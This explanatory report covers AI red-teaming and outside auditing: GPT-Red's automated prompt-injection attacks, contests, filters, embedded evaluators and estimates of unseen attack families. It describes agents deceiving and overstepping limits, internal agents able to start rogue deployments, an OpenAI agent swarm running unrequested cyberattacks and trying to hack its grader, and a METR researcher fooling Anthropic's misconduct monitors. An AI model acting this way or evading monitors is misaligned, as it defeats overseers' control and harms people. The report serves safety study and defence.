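To make the test harder, OpenAI sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. It also kept some groups of tasks out of training, including all those involving coding agents. GPT-5.6 resisted between about half and 89% of the attacks in these tests. Some of what it learned therefore carried over to stronger attacks and unfamiliar tasks, but GPT-Red had written both the training and test attacks.

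Attacks written by people come closer to testing a model against new families of attack. When OpenAI replayed recorded attacks from Gray Swan's contest, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them, though the grader wrongly counted one as a success. But nobody had revised these attacks for GPT-5.6, and Google's experience with Gemini 2.5 shows that replays can be misleading. The contestants' most successful strategy was also one that GPT-Red had used heavily.

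Learning to resist prompt injections, such as those in malicious emails, apparently did little to help GPT-5.6 Sol resist jailbreaks by users. In OpenAI's own tests, without outer safeguards, it resisted jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 had. GPT-Red had less practice with jailbreaks, and the attacks that OpenAI added to GPT-5.6's training were prompt injections.

OpenAI also reports that its checks found no loss of GPT-5.6's normal abilities, and that the gains did not come from refusing legitimate requests. These findings are more convincing than they would be for a model trained only to refuse, because the defenders in GPT-Red's tasks had to finish their work to earn a reward.

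### The comparison with human testers

OpenAI announced that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. The comparison used a copy of Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest that OpenAI built. The only target was GPT-5.1, and every attack was an instruction planted in something the model would read.

The human testers had some disadvantages. Gray Swan added GPT-5.1 partway through the contest, and it received fewer attempts than any of the other 12 models. Contestants couldn't see the models' names, so they couldn't use what they knew about OpenAI's models, whereas GPT-Red had trained extensively against those models. GPT-Red could also keep testing and revising its attack on GPT-5.1, while the contestants had 12 other models to attack as well.

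Being able to keep testing attacks seems to explain part of the gap. An ordinary copy of GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human testers when it had to write a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could test its attacks on GPT-5.1, and GPT-Red did better still.

It is also somewhat unclear what the percentages measure, because the announcement describes them as shares of scenarios, while the paper reports the same comparison as average attack success rates. Neither source gives the hours people spent, so a developer cannot work out from the results how many testers GPT-Red could replace.

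When people have already chosen the setting, the attacker's goal and the place for the attack, GPT-Red succeeds far more often than the contestants did. In Nasr and colleagues' competition, by contrast, the crowd did better than the automated search. The targets and scenarios were different, but GPT-Red is also a much stronger attacker than that search, because it learned from its successes during a very large training run.

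None of this tests whether GPT-Red can find a danger that nobody has described. OpenAI says in a footnote that the result does not make GPT-Red better than people in every respect, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it would miss. This is a good reason to keep human testers, and OpenAI plans to continue using its own staff and testers from outside organisations. It calls human red-teaming a critical part of its safety work, but says that people cannot produce enough varied attacks for training.

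The Next Web reports that human testers keep finding attacks that GPT-Red misses. GPT-Red is weak at attacks that develop over a long conversation and at hiding instructions in images. The first weakness is serious because Microsoft's testers had succeeded against Phi-3.5 with role-play over several turns. A human tester who discovers a new family of attacks could give GPT-Red an example and have it produce thousands of variants, because OpenAI has found that it follows such guidance well.

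Only people inside OpenAI can currently do this. The company keeps GPT-Red private so that criminals cannot use it, which also prevents universities and specialist firms from using it to test other developers' models.

### Retraining or adding a filter

A developer can also respond to a failure by adding a filter, a separate program that checks what goes into the model or comes out of it. The bookshop could block any reply that contains the murderer's name. This would stop the quiz and the crossword at once, without retraining. But it would also block harmless replies that name the character, and it would miss a reply that referred to the murderer as "the victim's brother-in-law".

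Adding a filter is quicker than retraining a model and leaves the model's other abilities alone. But filters are usually trained on examples of attacks, so attackers can adapt to them too. Nasr and colleagues tested four filters that look for malicious prompts. Their automated attacks got past three of them more than 90% of the time and past the fourth 71% of the time. Combining several filters did not solve the problem. Many of the successful attacks looked like routine office instructions, and a filter strict enough to stop them would also block much legitimate text. The researchers still consider filters useful against unskilled attackers.

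Shi and colleagues prefer to improve the model itself because filters don't fix the underlying problem, which is that the model confuses its user's instructions with text it is only supposed to read. Yet in one of their tests, using the calendar tool, adding a warning at the end of the prompt that told Gemini not to reveal private information reduced TAP's success rate more than retraining did.

| Defence | Attack success rate per conversation |
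|---|---|
| Warning only, on Gemini 2.0 | 10.8% |
| Retraining only, on Gemini 2.5 | 94.6% |
| Retraining and warning, on Gemini 2.5 | 6.2% |

The warning could stop an assistant from sharing private details that the user wants shared, such as a passport number that a travel agent needs, and these figures don't measure that effect. A retrained model can in principle learn to tell when the user wants details shared and when they don't, although Gemini 2.5 had evidently not learned to do so reliably.

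OpenAI used both methods for GPT-5.6. It retrained the model to resist prompt injection, but for dangerous cybersecurity requests it also strengthened the protections around the model. Some of these monitor the model's internal activity and can stop an answer partway through. OpenAI says the new cybersecurity safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as before. They also interrupt legitimate users, who can send the same request to a less capable model.

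When a developer responds to a reported jailbreak by adding a filter, the product may pass a retest even though the model itself is as easy to break as before. The same attack could work in any product that uses the model without that filter.

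## Independent auditors inside AI companies

An auditor inside the company can find out whether the developer has retrained the model or put a filter around it, which a tester who attacks only the finished product cannot tell. The auditor can look at the training records and the filter's settings, and can question the engineers who made the choice. An audit also covers things that prompting the model cannot reveal, such as whether employees follow the company's own safety rules and whether its evidence supports its public safety claims.

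### Checking a safety claim against private evidence

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company describes the dangers of its models and explains why it considers them acceptable. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which put the factor just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but conceded that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private data that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

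An attack on Claude could not have revealed this difference, because the model had done nothing wrong. The finding also affected the safety argument. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

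A company can also reach a reasonable conclusion on poor evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report on the same subject and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about the use of its model. METR objected to the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing, and said the answers were little evidence about the overall risk. A March review by METR (2026) was more positive. It covered an unredacted report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage Anthropic's work, so METR could also assess what the company had removed from the public version. METR found that Anthropic had generally represented the evidence clearly.

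### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR published its first Frontier Risk Report in May 2026, covering February and March. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to private information about how their staff used AI agents. METR considered agents that might deliberately cause harm inside the company that built them, and assessed whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

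METR's *Progress Report* (2026) assesses what the agents could do, using six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges. One challenge was to hack METR's computer systems, and another was to work out how to mimic sunlight. When results were easy to check, agents finished software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgment, stealth or an understanding of what an adversary would do.

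METR then looked for signs that agents might want to cause harm. It collected incidents from published reports, its own tests and the companies' private disclosures, and rated each by how far the agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and how hard it had tried to hide this. Agents facing difficult tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to benchmarks of models' tendencies or to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. An outside tester could have run those benchmarks but would not have had the companies' private incident reports.

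The third part of the assessment did involve an attack, but on Anthropic's security system rather than its model. A METR researcher worked inside the company for several weeks, acting as a misbehaving agent and trying to get past the software monitors for severe misconduct. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. However, the monitoring did not cover the researcher's notes and brainstorming. A real agent would have to do much of its planning in written reasoning, and METR judged that monitors with access to such plans would have caught them almost immediately. It concluded that the monitors would be very hard for current models to beat.

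That conclusion depends on the models' reasoning accurately reflecting their plans. METR tested how misleading the reasoning can be and measured what models can do without it. METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not deliberately trained the reasoning to look readable.

Overall, METR found that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. It also argued that regular assessments of a whole company would reveal more about this danger than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

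The companies had some control over what the public learned. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could then approve the release of non-public evidence, according to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which reposts METR's announcement. Readers can see METR's conclusions about agents in general, but they have to trust that the evidence left out would not have changed their understanding.

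### AVERI's four levels of assurance

The word "audit" could describe an afternoon with one document or a year inside a company. Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit think tank, to develop common expectations for audits. *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) reported its public launch in January. *The Launch of AVERI* (Brundage) states that the institute aims to make outside auditing of the most advanced AI "effective and universal".

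AVERI's main proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, 2026), appeared the same month. Brundage's co-authors came from dozens of organisations and did not all endorse every claim. The paper defines an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. The auditor needs deep but secure access to private information. The audit should also cover models that the company uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes decisions about safety.

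*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. Confidence in the findings rises with each level, from limited to very high, as auditors get more access and assess more of the company. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for frontier AI generally and treats AAL-2 as a near-term goal.

Two pieces of METR's work at Anthropic show why such a scale could be useful. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written with access only to the company's internal report, and the reviewers call their work "relatively lightweight". Two weeks later, METR published an 11-week investigation conducted inside the company, with interviews and internal data. A news story could truthfully describe either one as an independent review of Anthropic by METR.

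In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) doubts that the field is ready to promise this kind of assurance. A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules, but Cotra points out that AI companies do not yet make standard claims that somebody could cleanly verify or refute. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model would try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that the model learned in training to do well on it. Cotra still sees value in outside evaluators, but wants the evidence published so that other researchers can use it to develop standards.

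Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that each developer state specific safety claims, which evaluators then try to confirm or disprove in public reports. This would give auditors something definite to check, but it would not supply the missing methods of measurement.

### Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development and proposed a way to check that companies complied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he asked every leading developer to admit a team of outside evaluators and give them ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess training as well as finished models. He compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks.

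One of Dario Amodei's reasons was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for and tried to hack the program grading their work. Another was the weakness of a company's own publications. Anthropic's reports run to hundreds of pages, but Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes him as admitting that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

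In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research argues that testing a final model could not have caught the OpenAI incident, which happened much earlier in development. It adds that many dangers depend on a company's controls and habits, which evaluators cannot examine if they only have a copy of the model. Apollo has been preparing to work as an embedded evaluator, so it benefits if developers agree, but its point about timing is sound. The same point applies to the government institutes that test products shortly before release.

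Anthropic committed to the proposal immediately and has since brought in several organisations. Six days after the essay, it announced a partnership with Accenture, a large consulting company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will attack models, test safeguards and assess whether models behave as intended. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in such work over five years.

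On 15 October Anthropic said it had started giving METR employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received desks, company equipment and use of internal tools, with access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, a biological-risk non-profit, as an evaluator, and says the company is in early discussions with Hugging Face.

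By November, Amodei wanted legislation. The outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) lists testing and auditing as one requirement and embedded evaluators as another.

### OpenAI's narrower agreements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the terms.

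Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether:

- training gave models a reason to work secretly against the company
- strong tests and red-teaming can provoke such behaviour
- models have attempted it during internal use
- the reasoning behind an attempt would be detectable

Only the second of these is adversarial testing in the ordinary sense. For the others, the team needs training data, records of flagged behaviour and conversations with researchers.

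METR will look for bad behaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. METR can choose what to prioritise within the access it has agreed with OpenAI. The two organisations have also tentatively agreed to another test attack on OpenAI's monitors, following a recent exercise. Goodfire will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve training. Mowshowitz considers Goodfire's role closer to contract work than to independent evaluation.

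Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but says the agreements fall short of Altman's promise, because the evaluators get selected resources for particular projects rather than the general access an employee has. Selected access may be enough to test a stated claim, but it is less suitable for finding a problem that neither side thought to include in the agreement.

The terms of publication vary as much as the access.

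| Assessment | What the evaluators could use | The company's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at four companies, early 2026 | Internal models, their reasoning and private information | Each company approved the release of its non-public evidence |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October 2026 | One internal report | Anthropic could veto or redact the review, but did neither |
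| METR's study of research speed at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and did so extensively |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and staff | OpenAI can request redaction of confidential information |

Apollo also agreed to publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The restriction protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but makes it harder for an employee to alert the public through an auditor.

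### Friendship with the people under audit

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, thinks Amodei's proposal is naive. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an auditor given a million documents can get as little done as one given none. Auditors mainly need access to people. But those people can become friends, and auditors with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks find it difficult to criticise their hosts. Lilian Edwards, an emeritus professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

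Chiodo's two points are in tension, since an auditor who avoids the staff will miss much of what matters. METR's record is mildly reassuring. After 11 weeks at Anthropic, it publicly questioned whether the company had crossed its warning threshold and disclosed how much evidence Anthropic had removed. But embedded evaluation is only a few months old, and the effect Chiodo describes would probably develop slowly.

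### Redaction

Amodei said that Anthropic would keep the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information, but could not remove a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Chiodo told Krywko that a company which reserves this right in its first proposal has "already lost the game in terms of safety". Edwards expects decisions about redaction to be political and commercial. Under the October terms, Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it decides which information falls into the categories it may remove.

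METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of independent auditing inside an AI company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

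The missing evidence matters because the result was very uncertain. METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). One benchmark gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models, but the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and outside researchers might have weighed it differently if they could see it.

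Anthropic's stated reason for redacting audit evidence has some merit, because publishing methods that speed up AI research could worsen the race that Amodei wants to slow. A developer could instead share the unredacted evidence with government institutes, as Gray Swan did with its working attacks. This would let a second group check the auditor's judgment without informing competitors.

### Who selects and pays the auditor

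A company that can choose its auditor may choose a lenient one, or decline to renew a strict one's contract. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. Yet Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

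Accenture is large enough to survive losing a client, so it is less dependent on any one of them than a small firm would be. But it also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, and a finding that frightened customers away from AI could hurt that work. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, but developers give it access and free computing, and a company could withdraw either.

In June 2026 Anthropic proposed a stronger remedy for what it called "evaluator shopping". The Decoder reported that the largest developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a rating and assignment system would prevent them from picking the most lenient. Anthropic also aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

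### Shortages of time, access and people

Outside evaluators often have very little time. FAR.AI had 40 hours with ChatGPT Agent, and SecureBio had about a week with GPT-5.5. METR had 11 weeks at Anthropic, but its team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, so it spent roughly half a year of one person's work on a single question about one company. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

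Computing costs make evaluators more dependent on their hosts. Anthropic provided its models free for METR's study, mostly for analysing data. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said in October that testing a complete agent is still expensive, according to EconoTimes. The software around a weaker model can help it outperform a stronger one, so a cheaper test of the model alone may give the wrong answer. Repeating somebody else's test may also require the model's parameters, which developers of closed models seldom share.

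Chiodo says an audit team needs an expert for every role in the development team, because an auditor cannot assess work that nobody on the team understands. Six people cannot come close to covering every role at a large AI company. There are also few organisations to choose from. One of them, METR, has worked on risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, according to its website. Working with several competitors helps it notice when one company's practices are unusually weak, but a mistake in its methods could affect every assessment.

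An auditor that holds several companies' secrets is also a target for attackers. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its computing credit. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes that neither group obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security.

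Transluce found that models answer somewhat more cautiously when the user appears to work for an AI laboratory, so even an auditor inside the company may see unusual behaviour.

Almost all of this access depends on the developer's goodwill. Anthropic could veto METR's review of its misalignment claims. It gave up that right for later work, but without a law or a long contract, it could ask for the veto back. METR can also assess models without the developer's permission, as it did with several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* explains that it does this after release. By then, it is too late to examine how the company trained the model or used it internally.

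### What developers must do and what they have promised

Several laws and agreements now refer to outside auditors or evaluators. Some bind companies more strictly than others, and most let the company choose its own auditor.

| Arrangement | What it involves | Who chooses and pays | Adversarial testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois law SB 315 | Annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Normally the developer, which has to arrange the audit | Depends on what the audit has to verify |
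| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | The developer | One of the accepted methods |
| White House accord | Six companies hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026 | Each company | Not among the dated commitments |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Continuing access for METR, Accenture and others | Anthropic chooses; it pays Accenture but not METR | Part of Accenture's work |

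The Illinois law is the only one of the four that will require companies to undergo regular audits. The Transparency Coalition describes the auditors' job as checking protocols and compliance. If that is all they do, they could confirm that the developer ran the tests it promised without attacking a model themselves, and the audit would be no stricter than the developer's own safety plan.

The European rules put more emphasis on adversarial testing. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to conduct and document it, though their own staff may do the work. Companies that sign the code of practice, a voluntary way to show compliance with the Act, agree to use independent evaluators as well. They are exempt if the model is sufficiently similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they search for qualified evaluators and find none. Because so few evaluators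 are available, the second exception could matter a good deal.

The White House accord covers Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By the end of December each company is also due to form an internal safety team and publish a timetable for technical controls. Stan reports that minimum standards for those controls should follow by 31 January 2027, and that each company aims to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

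Companies can interpret the accord in very different ways. Anthropic describes its pledge as working with outside "auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI presents its November agreements as meeting its commitments under the accord. Apollo's project at OpenAI includes red-teaming, internal records and published reports. Another company that hired an accounting firm to read its policies could also say it had an auditor by the deadline.

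## Comparing the number, variety and cost of failures found

An auditor may spend weeks inside a company and report a single weakness, while a public contest can produce thousands of working attacks in a month. The table compares the main cases. "Unpublished" means the organisers did not report the figure. A question mark means it is unclear whether anyone has released it.

| Case | Testers | Time | Attempts | Failures judged valid | Known cost | Access | Was the model retrained? |
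|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood, 2022 | Contractors; Surge's number unpublished | 13 to 26 minutes per success with the tool | 6,396 training examples | About 3,700 | About $8 per success at first | Classifier's score and an editing tool | Yes, three rounds |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers, 2021–22 | 324 | November to June | 38,961 | About 13,600, by the testers' own ratings | At least $60,000 in pay | Chat | Yes, to make two safer types |
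| DEF CON, 2023 | 2,244 | 50 minutes per session | 17,469 conversations | ? | Top prizes worth about $13,500 | Chat | No commitment announced |
| Microsoft's Phi-3, 2024 | 17 staff | ? | ? | ? | ? | Unreleased versions | Yes; number of rounds unpublished |
| Amazon Nova, 2025 | Programs from five university teams | Three tournaments | 15,000 conversations | 4,386 | ? | Up to five prompts per conversation | Yes, by the defending teams |
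| OpenAI's biology experts, 2025 | 16 | ? | 179 reports | At most 16; exact number unpublished | ? | Unreleased product with early filters | ? |
| UK institute with OpenAI, 2025 | ? | May to August | ? | At least seven universal attacks | ? | Safeguards, internal rules and monitor's reasoning | Monitoring programs only |
| Gray Swan's agent challenge, 2025 | Nearly 2,000 | 30 days | 1.8 million | About 62,000 | $171,800 in prizes | Chat and planted text | ? |
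| Gray Swan's prompt-injection contest, 2025 | 464 | Three weeks | 271,588 | 8,648 | $40,000 in prizes | Planted text | ? |
| Scale AI, 2026 | ? | ? | 1,849 prompts per model | From under 1% to 44% of prompts | ? | Single messages | ? |
| OpenAI's GPT-Red, 2026 | One program | ? | ? | 84% of scenarios in one test | ? | Repeated tries on the target | Yes, GPT-5.6 |
| METR's attack on Anthropic's monitors, 2026 | One researcher | Several weeks | ? | ? | METR took no payment | Inside the company | Not applicable |

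### What each success cost

No row gives a full cost. The published sums cover only prizes, wages or a contractor's time, but they allow some rough arithmetic.

| Case | Share of attempts that succeeded | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| Agent challenge | 62,000 ÷ 1,800,000 = 3.4% | $171,800 ÷ 62,000 = $2.77 |
| Prompt-injection contest | 8,648 ÷ 271,588 = 3.2% | $40,000 ÷ 8,648 = $4.63 |
| Anthropic's crowdworkers | About 35%, by their own ratings | $60,000 ÷ 13,600 = at least $4.40 |
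| Redwood, first classifier | ? | About $8 |

Prizes cover only part of the work, so these figures do not show that contests are the cheapest way to find failures. Both Gray Swan contests paid an average of about $86 per participant. If each of the 1.8 million attempts in the agent challenge took one minute, which is only a guess, the participants worked 30,000 hours for less than $6 an hour. At the $20 an hour that Anthropic paid its Upwork testers, their time would have cost $600,000, or nearly $10 per success. Gray Swan also had to design the scenarios, run the models and judge the results.

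Redwood's $8 paid for 13 minutes of work, or about $37 an hour. The $8 apparently excludes the cost of the engineers who built the editing tool and the people who confirmed each injury.

The cost also depends on how hard the target is to break. Retraining the model doubled the time per success to 26 minutes, which would have raised the cost to $16 at the same rate of pay. The testers had not become worse at their job, so a rising cost per failure can mean that the model has improved.

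Attacking a model can still be far cheaper than checking its ordinary output. Redwood estimated that finding one failure by the first classifier in ordinary examples would have meant labelling about 30,000 of them, for about $10,000. Its contractors' attacks cost less than a thousandth as much per failure. However, the contractors mostly found borderline cases in strange prose, whereas random checks find failures that ordinary users would meet.

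The mix of tasks also affects the cost. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that planted instructions had the greatest advantage over typed attacks when the aim was a forbidden action, succeeding in 36.8% of user sessions against 4.2% for typed attacks. Gray Swan could have lowered its cost per success just by including more scenarios with that aim.

Who judges the failures can matter as much. In OpenAI's biology campaign, the cost per failure would be about seven times higher using the company's count of failures than using the testers' count.

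Finally, many successes use the same method. Dziemian and colleagues found that successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the prompt-injection contest. The total therefore reflects how long people kept trying and doesn't show whether they were running out of new methods. Prizes averaged less than $5 per success but nearly $1,500 for each of the 27 strategies the researchers identified.

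### Counting families of attack

Researchers seldom measure the diversity of attacks. Of the 76 red-teaming papers that Wan and colleagues reviewed, 66 reported an attack success rate and only 11 evaluated diversity.

To measure diversity, testers need a written rule for deciding when two successful attacks are of the same kind. New wording alone does not make an attack a different kind. In the invented bookshop, the quiz and the crossword count as one attack family and the fake editor as another. Testers should record the harm separately, because one family could make the assistant reveal a book's ending in one conversation and a customer's address in the next.

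Software can do some of the sorting. Gray Swan's researchers converted each successful single-message attack from the agent challenge into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They linked attacks on different scenarios if their similarity was above 0.9, where 1 is the maximum. Some of the resulting clusters covered at least five scenarios and two models, which exposed templates that people had reused. The software can still put two attacks that use the same method in different clusters if their wording is very different, so a person should check a sample.

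Testing whether attacks transfer gives more practical information. Testers can try each attack on other scenarios and models, then retrain the model against one attack and see which others stop working. If training against the quiz attack also stops the crossword attack, the two probably exploited the same weakness. If the fake editor attack still succeeds, the shop has a separate problem. Contest results may exaggerate transfer, because participants who beat one model could adapt the same attack for the next.

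Varying the wording still matters within a family. AISI tested whether 17 text models would admit to being AI. The phrasing of the questions explained 26–37% of the variation in their answers, while the choice of model explained only 10–18%. A tester who always uses the same phrasing could easily misjudge a model.

### Estimating what testers have missed

A count of families covers only what testers have already found. The Good-Turing rule, which Good and Turing used in code-breaking during the Second World War, estimates how likely the next success is to be of a new kind:

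chance of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once ÷ total number of successes

This works because each success can be treated as if it were the next one found. It would be new if no other success were of the same kind, which is true only of kinds that testers have seen exactly once. The share of successes that pass this test is a good estimate of how often further successes will be new.

Chatterjee, Diaconis and Holmes (2025), in *Estimating the size of a set using cascading exclusion*, prove that the average squared error is at most 5/(*n* − 2) for *n* observations, however many kinds exist and however rare they are. They also cite a tighter limit of 1/*n*, which means the typical error is at most 10 percentage points with 100 successes and one point with 10,000.

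A related formula estimates how many new kinds of failure would appear if testers did the same amount of work again. It takes the number of kinds seen once, subtracts the number seen twice, adds the number seen three times, and so on. *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015) gives the example of the naturalist Corbet, who trapped 118 butterfly species once, 74 twice and 44 three times. Applied to his full table, the formula estimates that an equally long second period of trapping would yield 75 new species. Chatterjee and colleagues warn that this formula is much less stable than the Good-Turing rule, because small changes in the counts can change the result a lot.

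Marcel Böhme applied these methods to software testing in *STADS* (2018). In his main example, a program generated files to test software that reads images, and each path through that software's code counted as a kind. After 12 hours and 63.6 million files, the program had found 447 paths exactly once, so the next file had about a 7-in-a-million chance of revealing a new one. After 24 hours, the chance was below one in a million. Before *STADS*, the person running the test could see only how many paths the program had found and when it had found the last one, which was a very unreliable guide to when it would find another.

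### An invented comparison of two teams

Suppose the bookshop hires two teams to attack its assistant. All the numbers below are invented.

| | Small varied team | Large uniform team |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 5 | 200 |
| Cost | $24,000 | $12,000 |
| Successes | 60 | 3,000 |
| Attack families | 20 | 8 |
| Families seen exactly once | 9 | 2 |
| Cost per success | $400 | $4 |
| Cost per family | $1,200 | $1,500 |
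| Chance that the next success is of a new kind | 9 ÷ 60 = 15% | 2 ÷ 3,000 = 0.07% |

The small team gives the shop two and a half times as many families of failures to train on, and each family costs less to find. The large team looks a hundred times cheaper per success, but 2,400 of its successes are versions of the quiz.

The shop also has more reason to keep the small team working. Of the team's 20 families, nine appeared once, five appeared twice, three appeared three times, two appeared eight times and one appeared sixteen times. The butterfly formula gives 9 − 5 + 3 − 2 − 1, or about four new families if the team did the same amount of work again. These estimates are rough, because with only 60 successes the 15% could easily be off by ten percentage points.

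The large team's estimate of 0.07% describes what that team would find by carrying on in the same way. It cannot cover methods that nobody on the team would try, so it does not show that the assistant has almost no weaknesses left. The small team found at least 12 families that the large team had missed. *STADS* has the same limit, since its estimates apply only to files that the testing program can generate.

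The result also depends on how finely the shop divides the families. If it counted every differently worded prompt as a separate family, nearly every family would appear only once, and the estimated chance of finding a new one would approach 100%. If it put every success in a single family, "revealed the ending", the estimate would be zero. The shop should therefore set its sorting rule before it sees the results and use the same rule for both teams.

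### Why adaptive attackers break the Good-Turing rule

The rule requires each success to be an independent draw from a fixed mixture of kinds, and human attackers meet neither condition. An attacker who finds a new trick will probably use it again, so a kind of success that would have appeared once may appear twenty times. The estimated chance of finding something new then falls, even though nobody has searched any further.

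GPT-Red and skilled human testers also use what they find to guide their next search, so a low Good-Turing estimate is poor evidence that they have nearly finished. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) studies testing programs that learn in a similar way. The chance of finding a particular error rises as such a program learns, and estimators that ignore this effect, called adaptive bias, substantially understate the remaining risk. An engineer who relied on those estimators might need to test for orders of magnitude longer to reach the level of safety they had indicated. Retraining the model partway through testing also changes the mix of attacks that work.

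The rule can also overestimate when one test reveals many things at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, describe an imaginary program in which the hundredth test reaches a long stretch of unexplored code. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from four to 1,021, and dividing by the 100 tests gives an impossible probability of 10.21. They instead count the tests that reach at least one such piece. Three tests do, which gives a sensible 3%.

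A developer could adapt this idea by treating each tester as one draw. Suppose 12 people attack a model and five of them each find a family that nobody else finds. A thirteenth person from the same pool would then have roughly a 5 in 12 (42%) chance of finding a new family. Someone who used one trick 2,000 times would count only once. The testers would have to work without sharing methods, and the estimate would be very rough with only 12 of them.

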